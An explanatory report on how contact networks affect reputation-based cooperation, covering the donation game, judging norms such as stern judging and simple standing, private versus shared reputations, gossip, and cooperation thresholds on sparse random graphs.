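# How contact networks affect reputation-based cooperation: fully connected populations and sparse random graphs

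## What are reputation-based cooperation and a contact network?

In reputation-based cooperation, agents help those who have a record of helping others and refuse to help those who do not. Biologists and economists call this indirect reciprocity, because the reward for helping comes from a third party rather than from the recipient. A contact network is the pattern of links that determines which agents can deal with each other, who hears about whom and who learns from whom. Much of the theory of reputation assumes that any two agents can meet. Most people deal with only a small part of their society, so it matters whether the theory's results still hold when most of the links are missing.

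### A game in which refusing pays

The standard model is the donation game. One agent, the donor, can give another agent, the recipient, a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. If c = 1 and b = 3, a donor who helps loses 1 and the recipient gains 3. If the donor refuses, both get 0.

If two agents each take a turn as donor to the other, the two games together form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Nowak and Sigmund (2005) give the general payoffs in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*. If both agents help, each gets b − c, and if both refuse, each gets 0. If only one helps, the refuser gets b and the helper loses c. With the numbers above, these payoffs are 2, 0, 3 and −1.

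Refusing is the better move whatever the partner does, because it always saves the cost of 1. An agent that refuses gets 3 instead of 2 if its partner helps, and 0 instead of −1 if its partner refuses. If both agents reason this way, each gets 0, but each would have got 2 if both had helped.

In direct reciprocity, two agents expect to meet again, so each can answer a refusal with a refusal, and helping may be in their interest. Models of indirect reciprocity deliberately exclude this. Nowak and Sigmund assume that no two agents ever meet twice, so an agent who is refused help cannot respond. Someone else has to respond instead, and to do so they need to know about the refusal.

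Suppose Ada is a donor today and a recipient tomorrow, and tomorrow's donor is a discriminator, an agent who helps recipients with a good reputation and refuses those with a bad one. Ada ends the two days with 2 if she helps today and 0 if she refuses. This difference depends on tomorrow's donor knowing her record. Suppose the donor knows it only with probability q and helps recipients whose record is unknown. A good reputation then adds 3q to Ada's expected payoff, so helping leaves her better off only when q is above 1/3 (in general, above c/b).

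Many models let discriminators compete with two simpler strategies. Unconditional defectors never help anyone, and unconditional cooperators help everyone, whatever the recipient's reputation.

### Four ways to judge a donor

*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) describes a social norm as having two parts, one for how to act on reputations and one for how to update them after an action. The second part, the judging rule, determines what counts as a good record. Four judging rules recur in work on networks, and each gives a donor a new reputation based on what the donor has just done.

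| Judging rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |

The four norms differ only in the reputation they assign to a donor whose recipient is bad. Simple standing is the most lenient, because a donor gets a bad reputation only for refusing to help a good recipient.

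Some papers misstate simple standing in their text. Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues (2017), in *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks*, print all four rules correctly in a table, but their written definition makes a donor bad for refusing a bad recipient, which is close to the opposite of the rule. *Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation* (2020) correctly states that the donor loses standing only for refusing a cooperator. Nowak and Sigmund use "standing" for a slightly different rule, which excuses the refusal of a bad recipient only if the donor was already good, so a bad donor cannot recover a good reputation this way.

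Sasaki and colleagues illustrate the differences between the rules with a chain of discriminators in which Z means to help W, who is good, but refuses by mistake. Z is now bad under every rule. Next, Y meets Z and refuses to help, as a discriminator should. Under simple standing or stern judging, Y stays good and X goes on to help Y, so only Z is bad. Under image scoring, Y becomes bad for refusing Z, and X then becomes bad for refusing Y, so Z's mistake leaves all three with bad reputations. Y could have stayed good by helping Z, but only by giving up discrimination and losing 1 unit of payoff.

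Under shunning, a donor who meets a bad recipient becomes bad whether or not the donor helps. Nowak and Sigmund call this "grossly unfair", but they also report that shunning won a computer tournament in which observers made errors and the game lasted only a few rounds.

Stern judging and simple standing, unlike image scoring and shunning, belong to the "leading eight", a set of rules known for keeping cooperation stable when everyone shares the same reputations. An observer using image scoring needs to see only what the donor did. Under the other three rules, the observer must also know whether the recipient was good, which depends on how the recipient treated someone earlier and on who that person was. In a network with few links, an observer may well lack that history.

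Whether reputations are public or private also matters. With public reputation, everyone consults one shared record of each agent, while with private reputation, each observer keeps their own opinion, so observers can disagree. If two observers use stern judging and disagree about whether the recipient is good, they will also disagree about the donor. When the donor helps, the observer who thinks the recipient is good approves and the other disapproves. When the donor refuses, their judgments are reversed. *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (2024) proves that in the standard model, reputations settle to a unique equilibrium under these four rules and a fifth, whether observers judge publicly or privately. Many observers can still disagree at that equilibrium.

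### Complete graphs and random graphs

Mathematicians call a network a graph. An agent's neighbours are the agents it is linked to, and its degree is the number of neighbours it has. In a fully connected population, or complete graph, every agent is linked to every other, so each of N agents has N − 1 neighbours and there are N(N − 1)/2 links. Theorists usually replace this with a well-mixed population, in which each round pairs a donor with a recipient drawn at random from the whole population.

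Any two agents in a complete graph may meet, but far fewer pairs actually do. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) ran a simulation with 100 agents and 125 donor–recipient encounters per generation. A hundred agents make 4,950 pairs, so at least 97% of pairs never met in a given generation. Full connection matters in such a model because it means that partners are nearly always strangers.

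At the other end are sparse graphs, and the simplest way to make one is at random. Take N agents with no links, go through the pairs one at a time, and link each pair with probability p, independently of all the others. The result is an Erdős–Rényi graph, after the mathematicians Pál Erdős and Alfréd Rényi. (As Barabási (2014), in *Random Networks*, points out, Edgar Gilbert introduced this version in 1959; Erdős and Rényi's own papers fixed the total number of links and scattered them at random.)

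Most of what a reader needs to know about these graphs follows from p and N. Each agent has N − 1 potential neighbours and gains each of them with probability p, so the mean degree, written k, is p(N − 1). Individual agents scatter around that mean. The exact distribution is binomial, but when k is much smaller than N the Poisson formula is close enough:

P(degree = d) = kᵈe⁻ᵏ / d!

Setting d = 0 gives e⁻ᵏ, the share of agents with no links. If play follows the links, these agents can neither help nor receive help.

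The graph's connectivity changes at two values of k. Newman's *Random graphs as models of networks* describes the first change, at k = 1. Below this value the graph consists only of small fragments. Above it, the graph also has a giant component, a single connected piece containing a fraction of the population that does not shrink as the population grows. The second change comes near k = ln N, where N is the population size. The expected number of isolated agents is roughly Ne⁻ᵏ, which falls to one at k = ln N, and when k is comfortably higher the whole graph is usually connected.

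The term "fully connected" can be misleading. Network scientists call a graph "connected", and sometimes "fully connected", if a path leads from every agent to every other, even if the graph lacks nearly all its possible links. As Barabási notes, a graph becomes complete only at k = N − 1.

The clustering coefficient is the fraction of an agent's pairs of neighbours that are linked to each other. In an Erdős–Rényi graph it is about p, the probability that any two agents are linked, because sharing a neighbour doesn't make two agents more likely to be linked.

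The table applies the formulas to a population of 300. The last row uses Barabási's estimate, ln N / ln k, for the distance between two agents in a random graph.

| 300 agents | p = 0.0134 | p = 0.038 | p = 1 (complete graph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean degree | 4 | 11.4 | 299 |
| Expected number of links | 600 | about 1,700 | 44,850 |
| Agents with no links | about 2% | almost none | none |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.013 | 0.038 | 1 |
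| Typical steps between two agents | about 4 | 2 to 3 | 1 |

At mean degree 4, many agents have far more or fewer than four neighbours. About five of the 300 agents have no links, about twenty-two have one, and about six have nine or more. The giant component holds about 98% of the population. A random graph is likely to be fully connected only if its mean degree is above roughly the natural log of the population size, which is about 5.7 for 300 agents. The graph with mean degree 4 therefore usually has a few agents cut off from the rest, while the graph with mean degree 11.4 almost never does.

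Low clustering limits what an agent's partners can tell it about each other. An agent with four neighbours has six pairs of neighbours, and at p = 0.0134 the chance that at least one pair is linked is only about 8%. If Bo and Cy both deal with Ada, they very rarely deal with each other, so Bo can seldom tell Ada at first hand how Cy behaves. In the complete graph, each of Ada's partners could in principle report on every other.

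Raising p gives agents more neighbours and also makes those neighbours more likely to be connected to each other. For 300 agents, the second change stays small until the graph is quite dense (going from 4 neighbours to 11 raises the clustering coefficient only to 0.038). Differences among sparse graphs therefore mostly reflect the number of neighbours, but differences between a sparse graph and the complete graph could reflect both changes.

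Real social networks are much more clustered than Erdős–Rényi random graphs. In data that Newman collects, the directors of large American companies have a mean degree of 14.4 and a clustering coefficient of 0.59, while a random graph with the same number of agents and links would have a coefficient of 0.0019. The networks of biologists, mathematicians and film actors in the same data are also more clustered than random graphs. Clauset (2019), in *Biological Networks, CSCI 3352 Lecture 3*, therefore treats Erdős–Rényi graphs as a baseline rather than a realistic model, which is also the sensible way to read simulations that use them.

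### Play, information and imitation

A line between two agents in a diagram can represent a play link, an information link or an imitation link. Suppose Ada is a trader. She has play links to Bo and Cy, the only people who ever ask her for help. Before she answers Bo, she asks Dee what sort of person Bo is. Dee never trades with Ada but has an information link to her, through which Ada hears gossip, meaning opinions about someone who is absent. Ada also has an imitation link to Eli, because at the end of the season she looks at how well Eli has done and copies Eli's way of doing business if Eli did better than she did.

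The harm depends on which of these is cut. Without Dee, Ada still meets Bo but cannot tell whether to help. Without Eli, she knows whom to help but has one fewer chance to learn that discriminating is advantageous. Without Bo, she has no use for what she has heard about Bo. Takács, Gross and colleagues (2021) describe much the same division in *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, observing that in human societies the networks of interdependence, communication and influence overlap only in part.

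Models often use a sparse network for one or two of play, imitation and information, and a complete network for the rest. Sasaki and colleagues placed 400 agents on a ring, each linked to its k nearest neighbours. Donors met only neighbours. At the end of each generation, each agent compared earnings with a random neighbour and copied that neighbour with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s·D)), where D is the neighbour's lead and s sets how strongly earnings count. At their setting of s = 1, a neighbour 2 points ahead is copied 88% of the time. But every agent kept an up-to-date opinion of all the others, so the information network was complete.

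In one of their 1998 simulations, Nowak and Sigmund did the reverse. Anyone could meet anyone, and strategies spread through the whole population in proportion to their success, but on average only ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each encounter. Both populations could fairly be called sparse, but results from one don't carry over to the other without further argument, because the missing links limited observation in this simulation and interaction and imitation in the other.

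(Graph theorists use the word more strictly. For them a family of networks is sparse if its mean degree stays roughly constant as the networks grow. For a single network of fixed size it just means that k is far below N − 1.)

Reducing the number of play links makes agents meet the same partners repeatedly. In the ring model, each agent acts as donor fifty times in a generation. With four neighbours, it meets each of them as recipient about twelve times, whereas the same two agents almost never meet twice in Nowak and Sigmund's well-mixed simulation. An agent who refuses a neighbour will soon need help from that same neighbour, who has seen the refusal. Some of what looks like the effect of reputation on a sparse graph may therefore be direct reciprocity, which the original theory was designed to exclude.

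With fewer imitation links, neighbouring agents can come to resemble one another. A cooperative cluster is a connected set of agents who mostly help one another. It is not necessarily related to the clustering coefficient, which counts links among neighbours regardless of how agents behave.

### Starting cooperation and keeping it

People who ask whether cooperation evolves may want to know whether a few cooperators can spread in a population of defectors, or whether a population that already cooperates can stop a few defectors from spreading. The answers to these two questions can differ even if all other conditions are the same.

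Nowak and Sigmund analyzed a well-mixed population of discriminators and unconditional defectors under image scoring. Every agent starts each generation with a good reputation, and in each round acts as donor or recipient with equal chance. Suppose that b = 3 and c = 1, every discriminator knows every reputation, and a generation lasts ten rounds on average. Their formulas then give a lone defector among discriminators a payoff of about 2.7, compared with 10 for each discriminator, because the discriminators help it only while its reputation is still good. Defectors therefore cannot invade. A lone discriminator among defectors earns about −0.9 because it helps defectors whose reputations are still good, while the defectors' own payoffs are close to zero. Discriminators therefore cannot invade either, even though they do well once they are common.

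In this case, discriminators take over if they make up more than about 41% of the population, and otherwise defectors do. A population of 300 would need to start with more than 120 discriminators, so cooperation is very hard to establish, though it is easy to maintain once established.

Cooperation can also break down after it is established. In a population without defectors, everyone has a good reputation, so unconditional cooperators do exactly as well as discriminators. Their numbers can grow by chance, and once discriminators are too rare, defectors can exploit the many agents who help regardless of reputation. Nowak and Sigmund saw repeated cycles of cooperation and defection in long simulations with random mutation. Cooperation lasted much longer when they left out unconditional cooperators.

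Many simulations don't test either case exactly. Sasaki and colleagues gave each agent one of the three strategies at random, so about two-thirds of their agents were willing to help from the start. Nowak and Sigmund's first simulation began with a random mixture of strategies, and half of the possible strategies would help a newcomer. High cooperation at the end of such a run shows that cooperation can win from a favourable start, but not that it could have spread from a handful of cooperators.

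Sparse links might change that. In a well-mixed population, the 41% has to be a share of everyone, since anyone may be the next partner. If an agent has four neighbours and plays only with them, two discriminators among the four make up half of its partners, even if there are hardly any others in the population. The formula assumes random partners, so its threshold does not strictly apply to such a neighbourhood, but a few discriminators who are neighbours clearly have better odds than the same number scattered through a well-mixed population.

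## When does reputation sustain cooperation if everyone can meet everyone?

In a well-mixed population, every agent can meet every other, so cooperation cannot fail because of missing links. Such a population is therefore the baseline for judging sparse networks. Theorists can now state exactly when cooperation holds among agents who consult one shared record. Cooperation is much harder to sustain when agents form their own opinions.

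Most of these results concern evolutionary stability. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone follows it, a rare agent who does anything else earns strictly less. This test shows whether cooperation can last once established, but not whether it can start. Unconditional defection is also stable, because a good reputation brings no benefit when nobody rewards it.

### How often donors must know a reputation

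As in the earlier example, Ada gains by helping only if the probability q that the next donor knows her record is greater than c/b. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, derive this condition for discriminators who also help recipients of unknown reputation. Their derivation adds a donor's immediate payoff to the payoff it can expect on its next turn as a recipient.

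If Ada helps a good recipient, she loses c and has a good reputation. The next donor helps her whether or not that donor knows her record, so she ends up with b − c.

If Ada refuses, she gives up nothing and has a bad reputation. With probability q, the next donor knows this and refuses her. Otherwise the donor doesn't know and helps her, so her expected benefit is (1 − q)b.

Helping is better when b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b. The calculation needs to include only one future turn as recipient because a reputation lasts for one such turn on average. Each act as donor replaces the old reputation, and agents are donors as often as recipients.

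With b = 3 and c = 1, helping is worth 2 for any q. Refusing is worth 2.4 if donors know one reputation in five, 1.5 if they know half, and 0 if they know them all. The two are equal at q = 1/3, and helping is worth more whenever q > c/b. Nowak and Sigmund published this inequality in 1998, and biologists often compare it to Hamilton's rule, under which natural selection favors helping a relative if the degree of kinship exceeds c/b.

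The threshold does not change if discriminators refuse strangers instead. Helping then brings qb − c and refusing brings 0, so the difference is the same. But good agents would get help only when the donor recognised them, which happens in a share q of encounters. Kim and Murase show that a population can cooperate fully only if its members help recipients of unknown reputation.

### Missing records and old records

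In this formula, q is the probability that a record is available when someone needs it. Kim and Murase call the problem of unavailable records "reputation fading" and take the model from Nakamura and Masuda's *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* (2011). They contrast it with a population in which each act has some chance of going unobserved, in which case the donor keeps its previous reputation, so the shared record is sometimes out of date but never blank.

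That difference can determine whether cooperation survives. If observers see only one act in five, a reputation lasts five turns as recipient instead of one, so a good one is worth 15 rather than 3. Ada's act has a one-in-five chance of affecting her reputation, so her expected reward for helping is still 3, the same as under full observation. Helping is therefore worthwhile whenever b > c. If instead donors can find only one record in five, helping brings an expected reward of 0.6 at a cost of 1, and cooperation fails.

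In a sparse network, an agent might have no record of a distant stranger or might rely on an outdated record. Sparse information will therefore do more harm in a simulation where reputations fade than in one where old reputations stand.

Kim and Murase's result has two conditions: agents must stay in the population long enough for rare observations to affect their reputations, and everyone must share the record. When opinions are private, rarer observation means that agents' views overlap less, which makes cooperation less stable. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (Lee, Murase and Baek, 2021) reached a milder conclusion for a model in which reputations and help vary by degree. Incomplete information mainly changed how fast opinions settled, even though opinions were private. The analysis covers only small departures from full cooperation, so it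 does not rule out problems after larger ones.

Punishment can sustain cooperation even when fading records make donors less likely to know a recipient's reputation. Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, and donors may give up 0.5 to take 4 away from a recipient they know to be bad. A bad recipient then loses 7 whenever a donor recognises it, and the required q falls from 1/3 to 1/7. The threat barely reduces payoffs in a fully cooperative population because donors rarely need to punish anyone. However, Kim and Murase find that when errors keep giving agents bad reputations, punishment can leave everyone worse off than universal defection.

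### Why image scoring fails

So far Ada has faced a good recipient, but a discriminator must also be willing to refuse a bad one. Under image scoring, with b = 3, c = 1 and full information, refusing saves Ada 1 now but loses her 3 on her next turn as recipient, so she does better by helping everyone.

Glynatsi and colleagues put the requirement in general form. Let R be the probability that an act earns a good reputation, and Δv the long-run value of having a good reputation rather than a bad one. Discriminating is stable only if

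[R(help) − R(refuse)] × Δv > c when the recipient is good, and

[R(help) − R(refuse)] × Δv < c when the recipient is bad.

For the four judging rules compared in this report, Δv = b. Image scoring ignores the recipient, so the left-hand side equals b in both lines, and b would have to be both larger and smaller than c, which is impossible. Fading does not help, because qb cannot be both larger and smaller than c either.

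The flaw has no effect while everyone is good. Errors create bad agents, whom discriminators refuse to help. Unconditional cooperators then earn more than discriminators and spread, and defectors can exploit them. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* attributes the finding to Leimar and Hammerstein and to Panchanathan and Boyd.

The table shows the four rules worked out for b = 3 and c = 1. The last column assumes a population of discriminators with a shared record and rare judging errors, equally likely in either direction.

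| Judging rule | Reputation value of helping a good recipient | Reputation value of helping a bad recipient | Better move towards a bad recipient | Agents with a good reputation in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 3 | 3 | Help | Half |
| Shunning | 3 | 0 | Refuse | Half |
| Stern judging | 3 | −3 | Refuse | Nearly all |
| Simple standing | 3 | 0 | Refuse | Nearly all |

Shunning gives agents the right incentives but still performs badly. A discriminator who meets a bad recipient becomes bad, so each bad agent makes one donor bad, on average, before getting a new reputation. Bad reputations therefore persist, and half the population ends up bad however rare errors are. Stern judging and simple standing let a donor refuse a bad recipient and stay good, which removes the conflict in image scoring and stops bad reputations from spreading.

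Image scoring can support cooperation without taking the recipient into account if observers sometimes forgive a refusal. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) describe this version, called generous scoring, in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*. For b = 3 and c = 1, and no errors, observers must forgive two refusals in three. A refuser then loses a benefit of 3 with probability 1/3, an expected loss of 1, which equals what it saved by refusing. As Glynatsi and colleagues point out, every strategy earns the same against such a population. The population can therefore drift away from cooperation.

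### How much error a shared record can absorb

Glynatsi and colleagues worked out necessary and sufficient conditions for stability in an infinitely large well-mixed population with public reputations. Earlier results mostly covered the limit in which errors almost vanish. Theirs allow errors of any frequency and three different kinds:

- μ is the probability that an agent receives the opposite reputation to the one the rule prescribes.
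- μₑ is the probability that a donor who means to help fails to do so.
- ε is the probability that observers mistake a refusal for help.

For both stern judging and simple standing, cooperation is stable exactly when

b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε)].

If all three errors occur 10% of the time, b must be at least 1.54 times c. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation remains stable until all three error rates reach about 22%. Equivalently, the product of the three accuracy terms must exceed c/b, much as q had to, so the reliability of information affects the incentive to help in the same way as its availability.

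Researchers had often found stern judging the most successful of the leading eight in evolutionary simulations. Simple standing is stable over exactly the same range of conditions, so that range cannot explain stern judging's success. Glynatsi and colleagues compared each rule with all fifteen alternative ways of acting on reputations. Deviators lost more on average under stern judging than under simple standing, which may explain its better record. Staying, a less famous member of the leading eight, tolerated the most error. Under this rule, a donor who meets a bad recipient keeps its existing reputation.

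These are generous margins. A population with a shared record can misjudge a good many acts and still keep cooperation profitable.

### One error, two opinions

The margins shrink once each observer keeps a private opinion. Suppose everyone thinks everyone is good, and Bo then mistakes an act of help by Cy for a refusal. Now only Bo thinks Cy is bad. Ada then helps Cy. The others approve, but Bo thinks Ada has helped a bad agent, so under stern judging Bo thinks Ada is bad too. Later Cy asks Bo for help and Bo refuses. The others see Bo refuse an agent they think is good, so they now think Bo is bad.

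Suppose everyone is a discriminator and a share x of the population thinks badly of any given agent. Under stern judging, an observer condemns a donor whenever the two disagree about the recipient. This happens with probability 2x(1 − x), which is nearly double x when x is small. Starting from 1%, and with no further errors, successive rounds of judging raise x to about 2%, 4%, 7.5%, 14%, 24%, 36%, 46% and 50%. This calculation simplifies the equations for large populations in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023).

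At 50%, a reputation is no more informative than chance. Observers approve of a defector's refusal to help whenever they think the recipient is bad, which is half the time, so defectors look as good as anyone else without ever helping. Kawakatsu and colleagues report that with private opinions and no gossip, stern judging always ends in universal defection, whatever the benefit, the cost or the error rates.

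Simple standing is less fragile. An observer condemns a donor only for refusing someone the observer thinks is good, which happens with probability x(1 − x). This is slightly below x, so disagreement fades instead of doubling. The drawback of this leniency is that a defector who refuses another defector can look blameless.

### What happened to the leading eight

*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested all eight rules under private reputation. In each round of the simulation, a random donor met a random recipient. Each of the other agents saw the encounter with probability 0.9, misread the act with probability 0.05, and updated its own list of opinions.

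They first held behaviour fixed in a population of 90, split equally among users of one rule, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, and ran two million encounters. Then they let strategies evolve in a population of 50, with b = 5 and c = 1. Agents tended to copy those who earned more, and new strategies rarely appeared. The table shows both results for the six rules with common names.

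| Judging rule | Users' good opinions of one another | Users' good opinions of defectors | Share of time the rule prevails when strategies evolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 88.4% | 7.5% | 30.0% |
| Consistent standing | 56.8% | 10.1% | 89.1% |
| Staying | 86.4% | 5.0% | 24.4% |
| Simple standing | 89.8% | 30.8% | 0.5% |
| Stern judging | 50.0% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| Judging | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.0%, without cooperation |

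The stern judges' verdicts did end up random. Under the formula of Glynatsi and colleagues, stern judging with a shared record and the same 5% error rate needs a benefit only about 1.1 times the cost. Here, defectors took over completely even though the benefit was five times the cost and observers saw nine encounters in ten.

Simple standing instead failed because its users thought well not only of one another but also of almost a third of defectors. Standing, consistent standing and staying were the only three of the eight rules that produced any lasting cooperation. Under these three rules, a bad donor who refuses to help a bad recipient stays bad, so defectors cannot regain a good reputation by refusing each other.

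Even standing, staying and consistent standing did not produce full cooperation. Under standing and staying, unconditional cooperators repeatedly displaced the rule's users, defectors then displaced the cooperators, and the rule eventually returned. Consistent standing kept defectors out most of the time, but its users had so many bad opinions of one another that the average cooperation rate rarely rose above 65%. A larger benefit did not help, because it let unconditional cooperators invade. Consistent standing also looks strongest when its only rivals are unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection. For benefits between about 1.5 and 5, Hilbe and colleagues found that a rule differing from it in a single judgment could invade.

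To separate the effect of one mistake from that of repeated mistakes, they also started a population in full agreement except for one agent's bad opinion of one other, and allowed no further errors. Under four of the eight rules, the population always returned to agreement. Under stern judging, it could split into two camps, each thinking well of its own members and badly of the other's. Such a split sustains itself because a member's own camp approves of whatever the member does, while the other camp condemns it.

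All this happened in a population where almost everyone was watching. Anyone could already meet anyone, so adding play links could not have helped.

### Gossip

Agents can reduce disagreement about reputations by gossiping. Theorists had long justified assuming a shared record by saying that gossip would create one, and Kawakatsu and colleagues studied how much gossip that takes. In their model, each observer first judges a donor on one randomly chosen encounter. Then, in each of T rounds of gossip, every agent picks a random peer and adopts that peer's opinion of the agent under discussion. In a population of N, gossip multiplies disagreement by e^(−τ), where τ = T/N.

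They also modelled gossip through a single source, whom each agent consults with probability Q. Two agents who both consult the source always agree, so disagreement is multiplied by 1 − Q². The two kinds of gossip have the same effect when τ = −ln(1 − Q²). A form of empathy, in which observers judge a donor by the donor's opinion of the recipient instead of their own, also has the same effect.

For stern judging, Kawakatsu and colleagues derived the smallest τ at which discriminators can resist invasion. With b = 3, c = 1, 2% errors in judgment and 2% failures to help, this τ is about 0.21. That corresponds to about 21 rounds of gossip between successive sets of observations in a population of 100, or 62 in a population of 300. With a single source, each agent would have to consult it about 43% of the time.

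This much gossip removes only about a fifth of the disagreement, so the cooperation it protects is limited. At the threshold, their equations imply that discriminators look good to about 60% of the population and defectors to about 40%. The extra help a discriminator receives is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which just covers the cost of helping the 60% of recipients it thinks are good. Raising τ to 1, or 100 rounds of gossip in a population of 100, brings discriminators' good reputations up to about 90%.

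Gossip also does not solve the problem of starting cooperation. Even well above the threshold, a population with too few discriminators ends in universal defection. Kawakatsu and colleagues found that biased gossip could help or harm cooperation, depending on whether it was too kind or too harsh and by how much.

### Forgiveness and watching the recipient

Forgiveness works well in direct reciprocity, where an occasional unearned favour can stop two agents from retaliating against each other. Schmid and colleagues tried it with private reputations by having observers replace a bad verdict with a good one 5% of the time, but this made matters worse. Under the standing norm, with 5% of acts misread, the share of bad opinions that the norm's users held of one another rose from 11.6% to 12.5%, and the share of good opinions they held of defectors rose from 7.5% to 13.9%.

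Forgiveness can cause the same kind of dispute as an error, because observers forgive separately. If Bo forgives a defector and Ada doesn't, Ada's next refusal to cooperate with that defector looks unjustified to Bo. Even without any misreading, generous users of standing thought badly of one another 4.1% of the time, while users who were not generous never did.

Schmid and colleagues also tried generosity in action, where donors sometimes help recipients they consider bad. Everyone can see the same act, so it causes fewer disputes. Under the standing norm, the share of bad opinions fell from 11.6% to 10.9%. When strategies evolved, only the staying norm benefited from this generosity, the best rate of generosity was about 8%, and cooperation remained far from complete.

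A more promising repair is to have observers judge the recipient as well as the donor. Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, extended the leading eight in this way, and in August 2026 Yukari Jessica Tham and colleagues applied the idea to private opinions. According to Kobe University, the most effective way of judging recipients was a simple rule that Tham and colleagues call recipient image scoring, in which an agent who receives help becomes good and an agent who is refused becomes bad.

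Suppose again that Bo wrongly thinks Cy is bad. When Ada helps Cy, Bo now takes the help as evidence that Cy deserved it and changes that opinion. Under ordinary stern judging, Bo would still think Cy is bad and would now think Ada is bad too. Observers therefore get some of the benefit of gossip without talking to each other.

Tham and colleagues used the Fugaku supercomputer to test more than a million combinations of rules. They found 61 that were both stable and highly cooperative, all of which updated the recipient's reputation in some form. This is strong evidence that the mechanism works within their model, but Tham acknowledges that we don't yet know whether people judge each other this way.

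People can also agree on a reputation that is wrong. If a donor refuses to help Cy by mistake, everyone who sees it may think badly of Cy, even though Cy did nothing. Tham warns that the same tendency could contribute to exclusion and bullying.

Gossip and recipient image scoring both rely on information links. In the gossip model any agent can ask any other, and recipient image scoring works only for agents who see the encounter. Letting every agent play every other does not provide these links, so agents can still lack records of one another or hold incompatible ones. Hilbe and colleagues suspect that networks would make this worse, since an agent who sees only its own neighbourhood will miss encounters that its neighbours see.

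## How can a small cluster of cooperators survive on a sparse network?

On a sparse network, a few cooperators who are neighbours give much of their help to each other. Some of this advantage does not depend on reputation, so the simplest starting point is agents who have no reputations and help either all their neighbours or none.

### How copying neighbours groups cooperators

Suppose agents play with and copy only their neighbours. An agent who switches to cooperation must have copied a cooperating neighbour, so it starts out next to at least one other cooperator. Likewise, an agent who switches to defection starts out next to a defector. Over time, each type has more neighbours of its own type than it would by chance, even though agents don't choose their partners.

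Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, calculated how strong this grouping is. In each step of their model a random agent dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty place with chances proportional to their fitness. (In a social setting, "dying" means dropping one's strategy and taking over a neighbour's.) Fitness is a fixed baseline plus a small contribution from the game. If everyone has k neighbours and a share x of the population cooperates, the probability that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates settles at

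x + (1 − x)/(k − 1).

When 5% of the population cooperates, about 37% of a cooperator's neighbors also cooperate if each individual has k = 4 neighbors, and about 10% do if k = 20. In a well-mixed population, the share would be 5%.

### Why b/c must exceed k

Now take a cooperator and a defector who compete for the same empty place. Each has k − 1 other neighbours. Whatever x is, the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperator among these neighbours than the defector has, and this extra neighbour is worth b. But the cooperator also pays c for each of its k neighbours, while the defector pays nothing. The cooperator's lead is therefore b − ck, which is positive when

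b/c > k.

With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation meets this condition on a ring where everyone has two neighbours, but not when everyone has four. If everyone had twenty neighbours (k = 20), the benefit would have to be more than twenty times the cost.

Passing the test gives a lone cooperator only a small advantage. Ohtsuki and colleagues start with one cooperator among defectors and ask how often its descendants take over the whole population. If the game made no difference, this would happen with probability 1/N, where N is the population size. Selection "favours" cooperation when a lone cooperator's probability of taking over is above 1/N and that of a lone defector among cooperators is below 1/N. Under weak selection both probabilities stay close to 1/N, so in a population of 100 a lone cooperator dies out about 99 times in 100 even when the rule is satisfied.

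The derivation also assumes a population much larger than k, the same number of neighbours for everyone, and a network without loops. Large random graphs come close to the last condition. The update rule matters more. If an agent weighs its own payoff along with its neighbours' when deciding whom to copy, b/c must exceed k + 2. If a successful agent instead reproduces and its offspring replaces a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation, however large b is. Under this rule, the competing cooperator and defector are next to each other, so the cooperator helps its rival. That cancels the cooperator's one-neighbour advantage and leaves only the cost of cooperating.

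In simulations on random graphs with uneven degrees, Ohtsuki and colleagues found that the rule works fairly well if k is the mean degree, though it fit worse at k = 10 than at lower values. They used only connected graphs, so none had the isolated agents that a true Erdős–Rényi graph has.

*A Condition for Cooperation in a Game on Complex Networks* (2010) sets the critical b/c ratio at the mean degree of an agent's neighbours instead of the mean degree of the network. The neighbours' mean is higher because agents with many links are neighbours of many others. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with mean degree k, it is k + 1, so a graph with mean degree 4 would need b/c above 5. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* gives a critical ratio of about the mean degree for large uneven networks, provided that all agents update equally often. The two thresholds differ by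 about 1 on an Erdős–Rényi graph, but would differ much more on a network with a few enormous hubs.

### Simulations that vary the number of links

In many simulations, the share of cooperators peaks at a particular mean degree, whereas the rule alone implies that fewer links are always better. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2006) found such peaks on random, small-world and scale-free networks in *Effects of average degree on cooperation in networked evolutionary game*.

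Most of this work uses a game slightly different from the donation game. Two cooperators get 1 each, a defector who meets a cooperator gets T (the "temptation", between 1 and 2), and everyone else gets 0. T is therefore the ratio of the payoff for defecting against a cooperator to the payoff for mutual cooperation. In the donation game that ratio is b/(b − c), so T = 1.25 corresponds to b/c = 5 and T = 1.05 to b/c = 21. The match is imperfect because a cooperator who meets a defector loses nothing in this game, which makes the dilemma milder.

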